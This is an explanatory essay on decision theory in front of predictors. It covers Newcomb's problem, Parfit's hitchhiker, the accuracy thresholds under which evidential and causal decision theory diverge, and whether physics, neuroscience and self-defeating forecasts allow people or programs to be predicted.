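# Whether an agent's actions can be predicted, and what follows for decisions made in front of a predictor

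## Newcomb's problem, the stranded hitchhiker and the accuracy a predictor needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it knows what it wants but is uncertain about the world. In most of its problems, the uncertain part of the world has nothing to do with the agent's own thinking. Whether it rains, for example, doesn't depend on who brings an umbrella. A smaller family of problems adds a predictor, meaning anyone who forecasts what the agent will do and acts on that forecast before the agent has chosen. Weak predictors are common in everyday life, such as a lender assessing a borrower or a shopkeeper deciding which customers can pay next week. Philosophers have mostly argued about much stronger predictors, in stories where the forecast is almost never wrong and a fortune or a life depends on it.

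Two common stories about predictors are Newcomb's problem, which involves boxes of money, and the stranded hitchhiker, which involves a driver in a desert. Both assume that the predictor is accurate. The accuracy needed can be calculated, and it is far lower than the stories suggest.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, according to *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010), but never published it. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he called "the most consequential party I have attended" (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick published the problem in 1969, and philosophers have disagreed about it ever since.

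A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nobody can now alter the contents, and the chooser knows all of this except what the forecast was.

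| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But with a good predictor, people who take both nearly always end up in the right-hand column, and those who take one in the left.

Nozick restated the rules in a guest piece for a *Scientific American* column, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). The predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology and who measures the state of the chooser's brain before forecasting. Nozick also included a rule to stop the chooser from getting around the predictor by randomizing. If the predictor foresees that the chooser will leave the decision to a random event, the opaque box stays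 empty. In his original essay, he set aside backward causation, so the choice cannot affect whether the box was filled.

Martin Gardner presented the problem in his column in July 1973, and Nozick went through the letters readers sent in response. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve it, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. The other 22 either proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. According to Wolpert and Benford, Newcomb himself said he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

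### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the stranded hitchhiker problem, the predictor is an ordinary person. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. A stranger, the only other driver for miles, stops. Parfit cannot pay on the spot, but he promises a large reward if the stranger drives him home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for himself, a trait he calls being "never self-denying". Once he was home, handing over the reward would be worse for him, so he would not do it. He knows this and the stranger can tell, so he spends the night in the desert. The stranger would have driven him home if he had been disposed to keep his promises even when doing so was worse for him.

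Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide at the roadside to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller can decide to pay, he must already believe that he is not the never-self-denying person the story describes.

The version now standard comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which raised the stakes and put numbers on them. The traveller is dying in the desert. The driver will take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the traveller, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

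With those figures, the hitchhiker's problem clearly resembles Newcomb's. The driver is the predictor, the rescue is the million, and the fare is the thousand that the chooser can leave or take. But when the fare is due, the hitchhiker is already in the city and knows that the driver expected payment, whereas Newcomb's chooser has to act without knowing the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore pair the hitchhiker with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

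### Three decision theories and their verdicts

Three theories dominate the discussion of these cases. Under all three, an agent should take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ in which probability they use, that is, in how the agent should imagine the world in which it performs a given act.

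An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, as an onlooker would after hearing what the agent had done. In Newcomb's problem, learning that you took only the opaque box is very good news because the million is then probably inside, so an EDT agent takes only that box.

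Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act that the agent can expect to cause the best outcome, treating whatever the act cannot affect as fixed. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the agent's choice cannot change their contents. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains, so CDT recommends taking both.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, treats a decision as the output of a procedure, much as 7336 is the output of a calculator adding 6288 and 1048. Two working calculators will show the same sum although neither causes the other's answer. On this view, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. The agent should therefore choose as if it were determining the output of its procedure wherever anyone runs or models it, including in the predictor's head, so in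 Newcomb's problem it should take only one box.

### The threshold

How accurate must the predictor be before EDT and CDT disagree? M is the large prize, K is the small one, and R is the probability that the prediction is right given the act chosen. For now, we assume that R is the same for both acts.

Someone who takes only the opaque box finds the million in it if the predictor was right:

Expected payoff of one box = R × M

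Someone who takes both is sure of K, and finds the million as well only if the predictor was wrong:

Expected payoff of both boxes = K + (1 − R) × M

One box has the higher expected payoff when R × M is greater than K + (1 − R) × M. Collecting the terms in R gives 2 × R × M > M + K, and dividing by 2M gives

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

With the usual prizes K/(2M) is 0.0005, so the threshold is 0.5005. The statistician Radford Neal derives the same figure in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), and he also works the case R = 0.9. A one-boxer can then expect 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. A two-boxer has one chance in ten of $1,001,000, worth $100,100, and nine chances in ten of $1,000, worth $900, for a total of $101,000. The same sum for other values of R shows how fast the gap opens:

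| R | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold is so low because the prizes are so unequal. The probability that the million is there is higher for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer by 2R − 1. One-boxing costs $1,000, a thousandth of the large prize, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point covers the cost. If the large prize is reduced, the predictor has to be more accurate. The threshold is 0.505 when M is 100 times K, and 0.55 when M is ten times K, a figure Neal also gives. If M were only twice K, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time, and if the two prizes were equal, no predictor could be accurate enough.

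A predictor's accuracy is *useful* here if it is high enough to change which option has the higher expected payoff in a given decision. Usefulness therefore depends on the prizes as well as the predictor, and the same forecaster may be useful when a million is at stake but not when only five thousand is.

The derivation assumes that the second half-million is worth as much to the chooser as the first. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner had computed the 0.5005 cutoff themselves, and Nozick remarked that they either cared only about expected money or made this same assumption about its value. The assumption matters little because, as Neal says, anyone who values money differently can adjust the amounts until the differences in value are in the right proportion.

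For a CDT agent there is no threshold. It assigns the same probability p to the box being full whichever act it considers, since neither act can change the contents. Taking one box is then worth p × M and taking both is worth p × M + K, so taking both is better by K whatever the value of R. For an FDT agent the evidential calculation holds as long as the predictor succeeds by modelling the agent's reasoning. A bare statistical association is not enough, just as two calculators being the same colour does not make their answers match. An FDT agent therefore needs to know how the predictor gets its results as well as how often it is right.

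### Right overall, and right given each act

People usually describe a predictor by its record, meaning the share of all its predictions that were correct. The predictor in Yudkowsky and Soares has been correct 99% of the time, and the one in Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) has been correct 90% of the time. The threshold, however, applies to the chance that a prediction is correct given a particular choice.

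A predictor's overall accuracy can differ greatly from its accuracy within each group of choosers. Suppose 1,000 people face the boxes, 950 of them take both, and 50 take one. A predictor that predicts "two boxes" every time, using no information about the person, is right 95% of the time overall but wrong about everyone who takes one box. A predictor that is right nine times in ten about each group has a lower overall accuracy, 90%.

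| | Right about the 50 one-boxers | Right about the 950 two-boxers | Right overall | Average winnings, one box | Average winnings, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "two boxes" | 0 (0%) | 950 (100%) | 95% | $0 | $1,000 |
| Right 90% of the time about each group | 45 (90%) | 855 (90%) | 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The predictor with the better overall record gives an agent no reason to take only one box. It leaves every opaque box empty, so taking both is better on any decision theory. The choices of Gardner's readers provide a real example with the opposite bias. A predictor that always predicted "one box" would have been right for 89 of the 126 who chose, or 71%. That is well above 50.05%, but such a predictor would put a million in every opaque box, so everyone would again do better by taking both.

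Let R1 be the probability of a correct prediction given one-boxing, and R2 the probability given two-boxing. Wolpert and Benford set out the expected payoff with these two probabilities kept apart, and the comparison from the last section then becomes

R1 + R2 − 1 > K/M

When R1 and R2 are equal, this reduces to the earlier threshold. For a predictor that always predicts "two boxes", R1 is 0 and R2 is 1, so the left-hand side is zero. The same is true of any predictor whose prediction doesn't depend on the chooser, such as one that tosses a coin. With the usual prizes, a predictor is useful if the left-hand side is over 0.001.

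Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with identifying another way to misread a record, which he raised in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975, reprinted in 1978). "Right 90% of the time" can naturally mean that 90% of the people the predictor expected to take one box did so. That is the probability of the act given the prediction. EDT needs the probability of the prediction given the act, and Levi proved that the first does not determine the second. The two can differ widely, as in the second row of the table, where the predictor expects one-boxing from 45 one-boxers and, by mistake, from 95 two-boxers. Only 45 of its 140 "one box" forecasts (32%) are correct, even though R is 0.9 for both acts.

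Levi concluded that the problem as usually stated has no determinate solution. Neal thinks it more natural to stipulate R for each act from the start, since that measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people favour each option, and most later writers have done the same. Wolpert and Benford hold that accuracy is irrelevant, because the story doesn't specify whether choice and prediction are linked or independent, and each of the rival arguments tacitly depends on one answer. Neal replies, rightly it seems, that the predictor would have no skill if the two were independent, and the story is about a skilled predictor.

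### How good a predictor philosophers have assumed

In his 1969 essay, which Neal quotes, Nozick called it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be correct. He presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the probability of a correct prediction were only 0.6.

Taking both boxes at R = 0.6 would be a large mistake by the evidential calculation, since one box is worth $600,000 and both are worth $401,000. Only extreme risk aversion could justify it. Even someone who values $1,001,000 no more than $1,000,000 should take one box, unless they value $1,000 more than a third as much as the full million. So anyone who takes one box at 0.99 and both at 0.6 is probably not following EDT, and is certainly not following CDT. They may just find both arguments persuasive and let the predictor's record decide between them. Neal, who like Nozick favours two-boxing, believes that Nozick was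 wrong about people and that many would take one box at 0.6, but both men are guessing.

Later authors have mostly used lower figures than Nozick's near-certainty. Neal lists Arntzenius, Gallow and Ahmed, who each use 90%, and Ahmed and Price, who use 95%. He notes that Ahmed and Price's argument, which relies on one-boxers getting a better average return, would work just as well at 51%.

High accuracy still matters, because the chooser has to believe that R holds for them in particular, given everything they know about themselves, and a success rate taken from other people does not guarantee that. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, a chooser with an unusual history may suspect that they belong to the other 10%, and so remain unpersuaded even if the predictor's accuracy is above the threshold. Neal points out that this suspicion is much harder to keep up if the predictor is right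 about 99.99% of people.

Two questions remain open. Can anyone, by any method, forecast a person's choice well enough to keep R above the threshold for both acts, even when the person has had time to think and knows about the forecast? If so, is the agent better off for being predictable, as the traveller in the desert would have been if the stranger had read a different answer in his face?

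## Determinism, predictability and what physics lets an observer know

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. It could be true even if no predictor in the world could reliably tell what a chooser will do, because a predictor also has to obtain the relevant facts and finish the calculation before the chooser acts.

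The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated determinism and predictability as the same idea in 1820. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could carry out any calculation. To this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". The philosopher Karl Popper still defined determinism in terms of predictability in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* rejects equating the two. No intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power that Laplace's story needs, and the entry concludes that for finite agents, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all".

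In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Mary goes outside at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay out longer. A month earlier, the star's light was still outside the solar system, so even a complete description of the solar system at that date would not have determined what she did. To determine her action a month ahead, the description has to cover a sphere one light-month in radius. A predictor on Earth cannot have that description in time, because nothing travels faster than light, so information about the incoming starlight cannot arrive before the starlight does.

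Predictability doesn't require determinism either. Suppose a mirror lets 999 of every 1,000 photons through and reflects the other one, and nothing determines beforehand which photon it will reflect. Anyone who forecasts "through" each time is right 99.9% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world that follows strict laws except that, once in a thousand years, a particle appears from nothing somewhere within a thousand light years. Determinism is false in that world, but its astronomers could still predict eclipses.

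### Predicting acts and predicting odds

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines predictability without mentioning determinism. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he calls a system predictable if the laws of physics allow a technology that would let an outside observer learn enough about it, without destroying it, to calculate well-calibrated probabilities for what it will do. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The technology doesn't have to exist, or be possible to build in the next thousand years. Similarly, when physicists ask whether information can get from one place to another, they mean whether the laws of physics allow it, regardless of whether a telephone line connects the two places.

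The conditions rule out some easy ways to win. The predictor can't kill the subject to make his behavior predictable. Nor can it replace his neurons with microchips, which might make him easier to predict but wouldn't show how predictable he was before the operation. A predictor that answers "50/50" to every question has to show that the remaining uncertainty comes from quantum events and not from its own failure to measure something. Aaronson does let the predictor receive a running copy of whatever the subject sees and hears, so that it doesn't fail because of an outside event such as a phone call.

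A Newcomb predictor has to fill the box before the chooser starts to deliberate, so it must know in advance what the chooser will see and hear. Neal therefore supposes that the chooser deliberates in a room isolated from the outside world, and that the predictor knows the room's contents in detail.

Predicting the probabilities of an agent's actions requires less than predicting the actions themselves. Physicists cannot say when a given radioactive atom will decay, but they can calculate the chance that it decays within an hour, and they can say almost exactly what fraction of a large sample will have decayed by then. By Aaronson's definition, the atom is predictable. He argues that anyone who thinks our freedom would be threatened if our actions could be predicted with certainty should be just as worried if their exact probabilities could be predicted. He is interested in unpredictability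 where no observer could even calculate the probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Someone with this kind of uncertainty might say that a homeowner will default on a mortgage with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and refuse to be more exact.

If a predictor knows only the odds of each choice, its accuracy depends on how far those odds are from even. Neal supposes that every chooser randomizes, half of them taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, but cannot foresee how anyone's randomizing will turn out, forecasts the more likely act for each person and is right 80% of the time about each act, far above the 0.5005 threshold. If everybody took one box with probability 0.5, knowing the odds perfectly would give an R of 0.5 and would be useless.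 However, a chooser who knows which group he is in can work out what the predictor forecast, so an accuracy of 0.8 for each act no longer describes his own case.

Neal also mentions a rule from Aaronson that doesn't require the predictor to guess the act. If the predictor forecasts that someone will take one box with probability p, it puts the million in the opaque box with probability p. The agent should then set p to 1 according to EDT and to 0 according to CDT, so the theories still disagree even though the forecast may match the act only half the time.

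### How far ahead extra precision reaches

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) lists four reasons why a prediction may be only a probability. Physical events may be random, we may not know the starting conditions, we may not know our own place in the universe, or we may be unable to work out what a theory implies. Not knowing the exact starting conditions makes chaotic systems hard to forecast, because nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes.

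Suppose that the gap between two such states doubles at a regular interval D. Then

error after time t = starting error × 2^(t/D)

The forecast becomes worthless once the error reaches some size that matters, and solving for t gives

time until the forecast fails = D × log₂(size that matters / starting error)

One more decimal digit of precision divides the starting error by ten. Because of the logarithm, it adds about 3.32 doubling times, however many digits the observer already has. Take an invented system in which the error doubles once a day and the forecast fails when the error reaches one kilometre:

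| Starting error | Digits of precision | Forecast lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3 | 10.0 days |
| 1 millimetre | 6 | 19.9 days |
| 1 micrometre | 9 | 29.9 days |
| 1 nanometre | 12 | 39.9 days |

Each row requires an instrument a thousand times more precise than the row above and extends the forecast by the same ten days. Over a year the error doubles 365 times, so a year-long forecast requires a measurement accurate to 110 digits. The thirteenth digit already corresponds to the width of an atom and a forecast of about 43 days, so quantum mechanics becomes relevant long before the observer has enough precision to forecast a year.

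Aaronson knows of no fundamental principle of classical physics that would stop a predictor from measuring the starting conditions as precisely as it liked without disturbing anything, and Neal agrees that perfect simulation of a person would be possible in principle in a classical world. Chaos by itself makes prediction difficult, but prediction becomes impossible only if something else limits the precision of the measurement.

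A chaotic system may also have stable probabilities. Aaronson imagines that someone has measured every molecule in the atmosphere about as precisely as quantum mechanics allows, and that a supercomputer uses the measurements to calculate a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. Adding one butterfly could change whether the storm comes, but it would probably barely change the 23%, because the computer has already averaged over a huge number of possible histories.

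### Quantum randomness

Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the results of many measurements. Einstein believed that there were underlying deterministic rules that physicists had not yet found. If so, better knowledge might make the results predictable. Work that began with John Bell in the 1960s has ruled out the most natural version of Einstein's idea, and Aaronson uses a game to explain how.

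Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate, each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and each reply with a bit. They win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case they win if their replies differ. Suppose they fix all their replies in advance. To win whenever at least one of them receives a 0, Alice's reply to 0 must match both of Bob's replies, and her reply to 1 must match Bob's reply to 0. But then all four replies are the same, and they lose when both receive a 1. With fixed replies, they can therefore win for at most three of the four combinations of bits, or 75% of games. If they instead share a pair of entangled particles and use measurements to decide their replies, they can win about 85% of games, according to quantum mechanics.

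Since the 1980s, experiments have confirmed quantum correlations of this kind more and more firmly. So unless something passes between the particles faster than light, nothing fixed the results of all possible measurements beforehand.

Aaronson concludes that indeterminism in physics is now about as settled as evolution. That seems too strong, because determinists still have a few options. Aaronson thinks poorly of the one he discusses at length, in which the physicist Gerard 't Hooft supposes that distant particles, instruments and brains are correlated in just the way needed to produce the experimental results. Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, objects that the proofs of indeterminism assume experimenters choose their measurements independently of anything their choice could not have caused. He names de Broglie–Bohm theory as the most prominent deterministic rival. His own deterministic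 theory, so far only a proposal, would predict better than quantum mechanics. Neal notes that on the many-worlds interpretation, the apparent randomness is ignorance about which of many parallel universes we are in.

Most of these alternatives do little to help a predictor. According to Fourny, de Broglie–Bohm theory does not specify the initial conditions, so the predictor would still have to discover them. In a branching world, the predictor cannot find out in advance which branch it will be in.

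Still, a person whose choices depended on quantum events would be predictable in Aaronson's sense, because quantum mechanics gives the probability of each choice. The randomness limits how often a forecast of the act can be right. That limit is low only if quantum events affect the decision and leave the two options almost equally likely.

### Why an observer cannot copy an unknown quantum state

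A predictor needs to know the relevant quantum state to calculate even the probabilities of different outcomes, and the no-cloning theorem limits what it can find out about that state. Under the theorem, no physical process can turn one system in an unknown quantum state into two systems in that state.

The proof is short. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩, or in a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the numbers a and b fix the probabilities of finding 0 and 1. Suppose a machine correctly turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, so the machine acts on each part of a combination separately and adds up the results. From the combination it therefore produces

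a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

whereas two true copies would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The two expressions can be equal only if a or b is zero, which means the qubit started as definitely 0 or definitely 1. The machine can therefore copy only ordinary digital information.

An observer can't copy the qubit by measuring it first, because a measurement yields a single bit and destroys the rest of the information about a and b. An observer who already knows how to prepare the state can prepare it again, which is why the theorem applies only to unknown states. Quantum teleportation transfers an unknown state to another place but destroys the original, so a predictor couldn't use it to get a copy of the chooser and still offer the boxes to the original.

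Aaronson thinks a law of this kind is the only obstacle to copying a brain that is worth discussing. Someone can always imagine a technology that overcomes a merely practical difficulty, such as a swarm of scanning nanorobots, and he can find no fundamental barrier to copying in classical physics. He also points to research which shows, at least in a few special cases, how to build an object that interacts with the world in interesting ways while hiding the information an observer would need to predict it. That research doesn't settle whether a brain is such an object. Even though the theorem forbids a perfect copy, an imperfect one may be good enough for a predictor.

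### Aaronson's conjecture about choices

Aaronson sketches one way human choices could escape even probabilistic forecasts, which he calls the freebit picture. No known law fixes the universe's initial quantum state or gives probabilities for it. Some qubits, which he calls freebits, may have survived from the early universe without leaving any trace in larger objects from which an observer could infer their state. A freebit might reach a brain in the form of a photon and slightly alter the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores that govern whether a neuron fires. The neuron fires when it otherwise wouldn't have, other neurons follow, and the person decides differently. No observer could have copied the photon's state beforehand, and no record would have let anyone calculate the odds.

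This works only if three conditions hold. The amplification must be reasonably quick, and Aaronson suggests that ten seconds between the quantum event and the neural firing would be fine but a year would not. The photon must have almost no other large-scale effects, because the predictor could measure those instead. Its state must also not come from an ordinary object, such as a laser in the next room, because the predictor could examine that object.

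The candidate he discusses is the cosmic microwave background, radiation that was emitted about 380,000 years after the Big Bang and has filled space ever since. He doubts that it is enough on its own. The hot early universe that emitted the radiation may count as an ordinary source, like the laser. It would also be odd if people lost their freedom whenever they went down a deep mine, where the radiation couldn't reach them.

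The objection that worries Aaronson most involves a deterministic program that converses as well as a person does and breaks ties between equal options by consulting motion sensors in a gerbil's box. If the gerbil's movements depend on freebits, then disconnecting the box takes away the program's freedom, which seems absurd. Perhaps the noise in a brain plays the same role as the gerbil and differs only in being closer to the thinking. Aaronson replies that anyone could replace the gerbil with another without changing the program, whereas nobody knows whether the noise in a brain can be separated from the thinking.

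The objection matters more to freedom than to prediction, because a program that consults a gerbil is harder to predict than one that doesn't, whether or not it is free. Aaronson is sceptical of the freebit picture. He claims only that it is consistent with known physics and that evidence could refute it, such as evidence that people are as predictable as comets.

### How much detail a decision depends on

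Physics thus leaves it to neuroscience to determine whether decisions depend on detail so fine that measuring it disturbs it, or only on coarser features, such as which neurons connect to which and how strongly, that an observer could record without disturbing them.

The philosopher Mark Balaguer put a version of this question to neuroscientists, and Aaronson quotes some of the answers. Christof Koch said that nobody yet knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from amplified quantum events and how much from ordinary molecular jostling. Sebastian Seung thought it was a question for physicists. In a separate review, Haim Sompolinsky doubted that microscopic fluctuations play any role in thinking, but wrote that present knowledge could not rule out quantum indeterminism in some choices.

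Neurons are noisy. Singh and Levy (2017), in *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding*, simulated a neuron of the cortex and ranked the sources of noise in the timing of its spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal. Variation at the synapses, where signals pass between cells, contributed most, followed by random behaviour of the sodium channels and then thermal noise. The channels in Aaronson's story therefore matter, but they are not the main source. Despite this noise, each spike carried about three bits of information, enough to distinguish eight levels of input.

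A small disturbance may have no effect for a long time and then have a large one. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* reports simulations and experiments on neurons outside the body. Spike times usually shifted only slightly as the researchers varied the input current, but they jumped when the current reached a critical point. One displaced spike then altered the spikes that followed. This fits Aaronson's guess that most molecular changes don't affect a brain's firing, while the few that push a critical neuron over its threshold have a large effect.

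Irregular firing is weak evidence for quantum randomness. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model network whose output neurons fire by a deterministic rule, yet their spikes look random and occur at different times from one trial to the next. They look random even when the network sustains its own activity without outside noise. If living brains are irregular for the same reason, a predictor would need more precise measurements, but no law forbids making them.

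Other findings favour the coarse features. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from touch-sensitive cells in mice while the animals felt with their whiskers. The cells' responses to touch varied less than if each cell had fired at random around an average rate, and often as little as theoretically possible.

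*Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* draws on earlier work in which single cortical neurons responded very reliably to direct stimulation outside the body. Much of the variation in a living brain must therefore come from the surrounding network, although a large part of the variation in spike timing remains unexplained. In *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, a model network keeps a stable representation of its stimulus while its individual spikes vary widely.

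Averaging can produce a steady result from noisy parts. Suppose a choice depends on the combined spikes of 10,000 neurons, each of which fires ten times on average, with independent random variation. A single neuron's count typically strays from its average by about three, or 32%. The total averages 100,000 and typically strays by about 316, or 0.3%. Noise could then reverse a choice only if the two options were within a fraction of a percent of each other. This holds only if the neurons vary independently, which they would not if a jump in one cell spread to its neighbours.

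These experiments and models deal with touch, single cells and simple tasks, not with people deliberating about a choice. Small differences have much longer to grow when someone thinks for an hour. Most likely, coarse measurements would be enough to forecast choices in which one option clearly appeals more, and some close choices depend on detail that no predictor could safely obtain.

Neal came to a similar view in August 2026, though he described his opinion as only somewhat informed. He thinks it likely that a predictor could, in principle, measure and simulate a person closely enough to create a conscious being quite similar to them, which raises the separate puzzle of what the simulated person should choose. But for some people, the simulation would have a significant chance of deciding differently from the original, because their choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes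 to mind or whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation.

Aaronson explains that the simulation would have to be close to a full copy of each person to predict everyone reliably, because a person can base the decision on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend had an odd or even number of letters.

But a predictor doesn't have to be reliable about everyone to be useful. Suppose the simulation is right about everybody except a share c of choosers, whose decisions are so finely balanced that it does no better than a coin toss. Suppose also that one-boxing and two-boxing are equally common in both groups. R is then 1 − c/2, which is 0.95 if a tenth of choosers are finely balanced and 0.75 if half are. With the usual prizes, R falls to the threshold of 0.5005 only when 99.9% of choosers are finely balanced. The overall R doesn't apply, however, to a chooser who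 has good reason to think his own decision is finely balanced.

### Programs that a predictor can copy and rerun

Most of these obstacles disappear if the chooser is a program on a digital computer. Engineers design computers so that each stored bit is clearly 0 or 1, which is exactly the case in which the no-cloning theorem allows copying. Neal points out that a predictor could copy the program's complete state, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster computer, and have a perfect forecast before the original began to deliberate. The copy starts with no error for chaos to magnify, so the forecast stays accurate.

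The environment has to be artificial because the duplicate must receive the same inputs as the original. If the program gets video from the outside world, the predictor has to foresee the video too, and it faces the same difficulty as with Mary and her star. The source of any random numbers also matters. If the program generates them by a formula, the duplicate will generate the same ones. If they come from a quantum device, the duplicate may behave differently from the original, and the predictor knows only the probabilities. If they come from Aaronson's gerbil, the predictor may not know even the probabilities.

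Neal doesn't regard this as the standard Newcomb problem, which is about how people should decide, and he doubts that the right choice for a program must also be right for a person. But programs and people clearly differ in predictability, and the difference depends on access to the code. Aaronson remarks that even a program that could pass for human in conversation would look crude and mechanical to someone who could read, trace and copy it. An observer who could only talk to the program would have to judge it by what it said and did, as the driver in the desert has to judge the hitchhiker.

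## Predictions that the agent can learn of and defy

A predictor that can copy a program can find out what the program will do by running the copy in advance. It can no longer rely on this method if it has to give the program the prediction before the program acts, because someone may have written the program to do the opposite of any prediction it receives. People can defy predictions in the same way. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of predictability.

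### A lamp that defies forecasts

Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes a simple version, adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. A box has a red bulb and a blue bulb, and one of them will light at noon. At 11:59 an observer must press a red or a blue button to announce which bulb it will be. A circuit detects the button and lights the other bulb. The paradox comes from four premises:

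- The world is deterministic, so its state this morning and the laws of nature fix which bulb lights at noon.
- An observer in that world knows the state and the laws, and calculates without error.
- At 11:59 the observer presses the button that matches the result of its calculation.
- The circuit works.

An observer with perfect knowledge should calculate the right colour. But when it presses the button for that colour, the other bulb lights, so its prediction was wrong. Philosophers agree that the premises cannot all be true, but disagree about which one to give up and whether the conflict reveals anything about determinism.

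The circuit itself is hard to rule out. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that Newton's laws plainly allow such a device, and that anyone could write a deterministic program that reads a 0 or a 1 and prints the other.

### From Popper to Lewis and Richardson

Popper published a precursor to this argument in 1950. As Takács explains, once a system has information about its predictor, its behaviour depends partly on what the predictor does, so the predictor has to predict its own behaviour. Popper argued that no machine can do this completely. He relied on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. He concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic. That doesn't follow if determinism only means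 that earlier states fix later ones, since the lamp obeys fixed laws throughout.

In 1960 the brain scientist Donald MacKay applied the idea to people. Suppose a brain is as mechanical as a clock, and a scientist has calculated from its present state what its owner will choose. If the owner comes to believe the forecast, his brain changes, and the calculation no longer describes it. The scientist may be able to allow for this change and find a forecast that would be right if the owner believed it. But the same forecast might be wrong if he didn't believe it, in which case he would be right to reject it. MacKay called this the logical indeterminacy of a free choice.

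Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes an agent who can defy a prediction without having it announced to him. In Ismael's summary, the agent wants to avoid prediction and has the same information as the predictor. He repeats the predictor's calculation, finds out what the forecast must be and does something else.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, agree that an avoider who finishes this calculation will defeat the forecast, however good the predictor's data. They deny that Scriven can assume both sides have enough time to finish. If the avoider stops thinking after a million steps, a predictor that can run two million may be able to trace all of his thinking and get the right answer. An avoider with three million steps might trace that predictor, but a predictor with four million might then trace him. Either side can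 have enough steps to beat a given opponent, but Scriven's argument needs both to have enough at once. Lewis and Richardson call this the compatibility premise and see no reason to accept it.

Their objection doesn't apply to the lamp. The circuit has almost nothing to calculate and only has to act after the announcement, so it doesn't matter how much time and computing power the observer has.

### Which premise to give up

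Interest in the puzzle faded after the 1970s. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived it in 2010 by distinguishing prediction from outside the world from prediction within it. They reject the step from determinism to a successful forecast by someone inside. Write A for the colour that lights and P for the colour the observer announces. The circuit ensures that

A = not P

while a correct announcement requires

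P = A

No colour satisfies both equations. An observer outside the world makes a forecast P* that never reaches the lamp, so it only has to satisfy P* = A, which is always possible. For example, if the observer inside gives up and presses blue, the outside observer forecasts red and is right.

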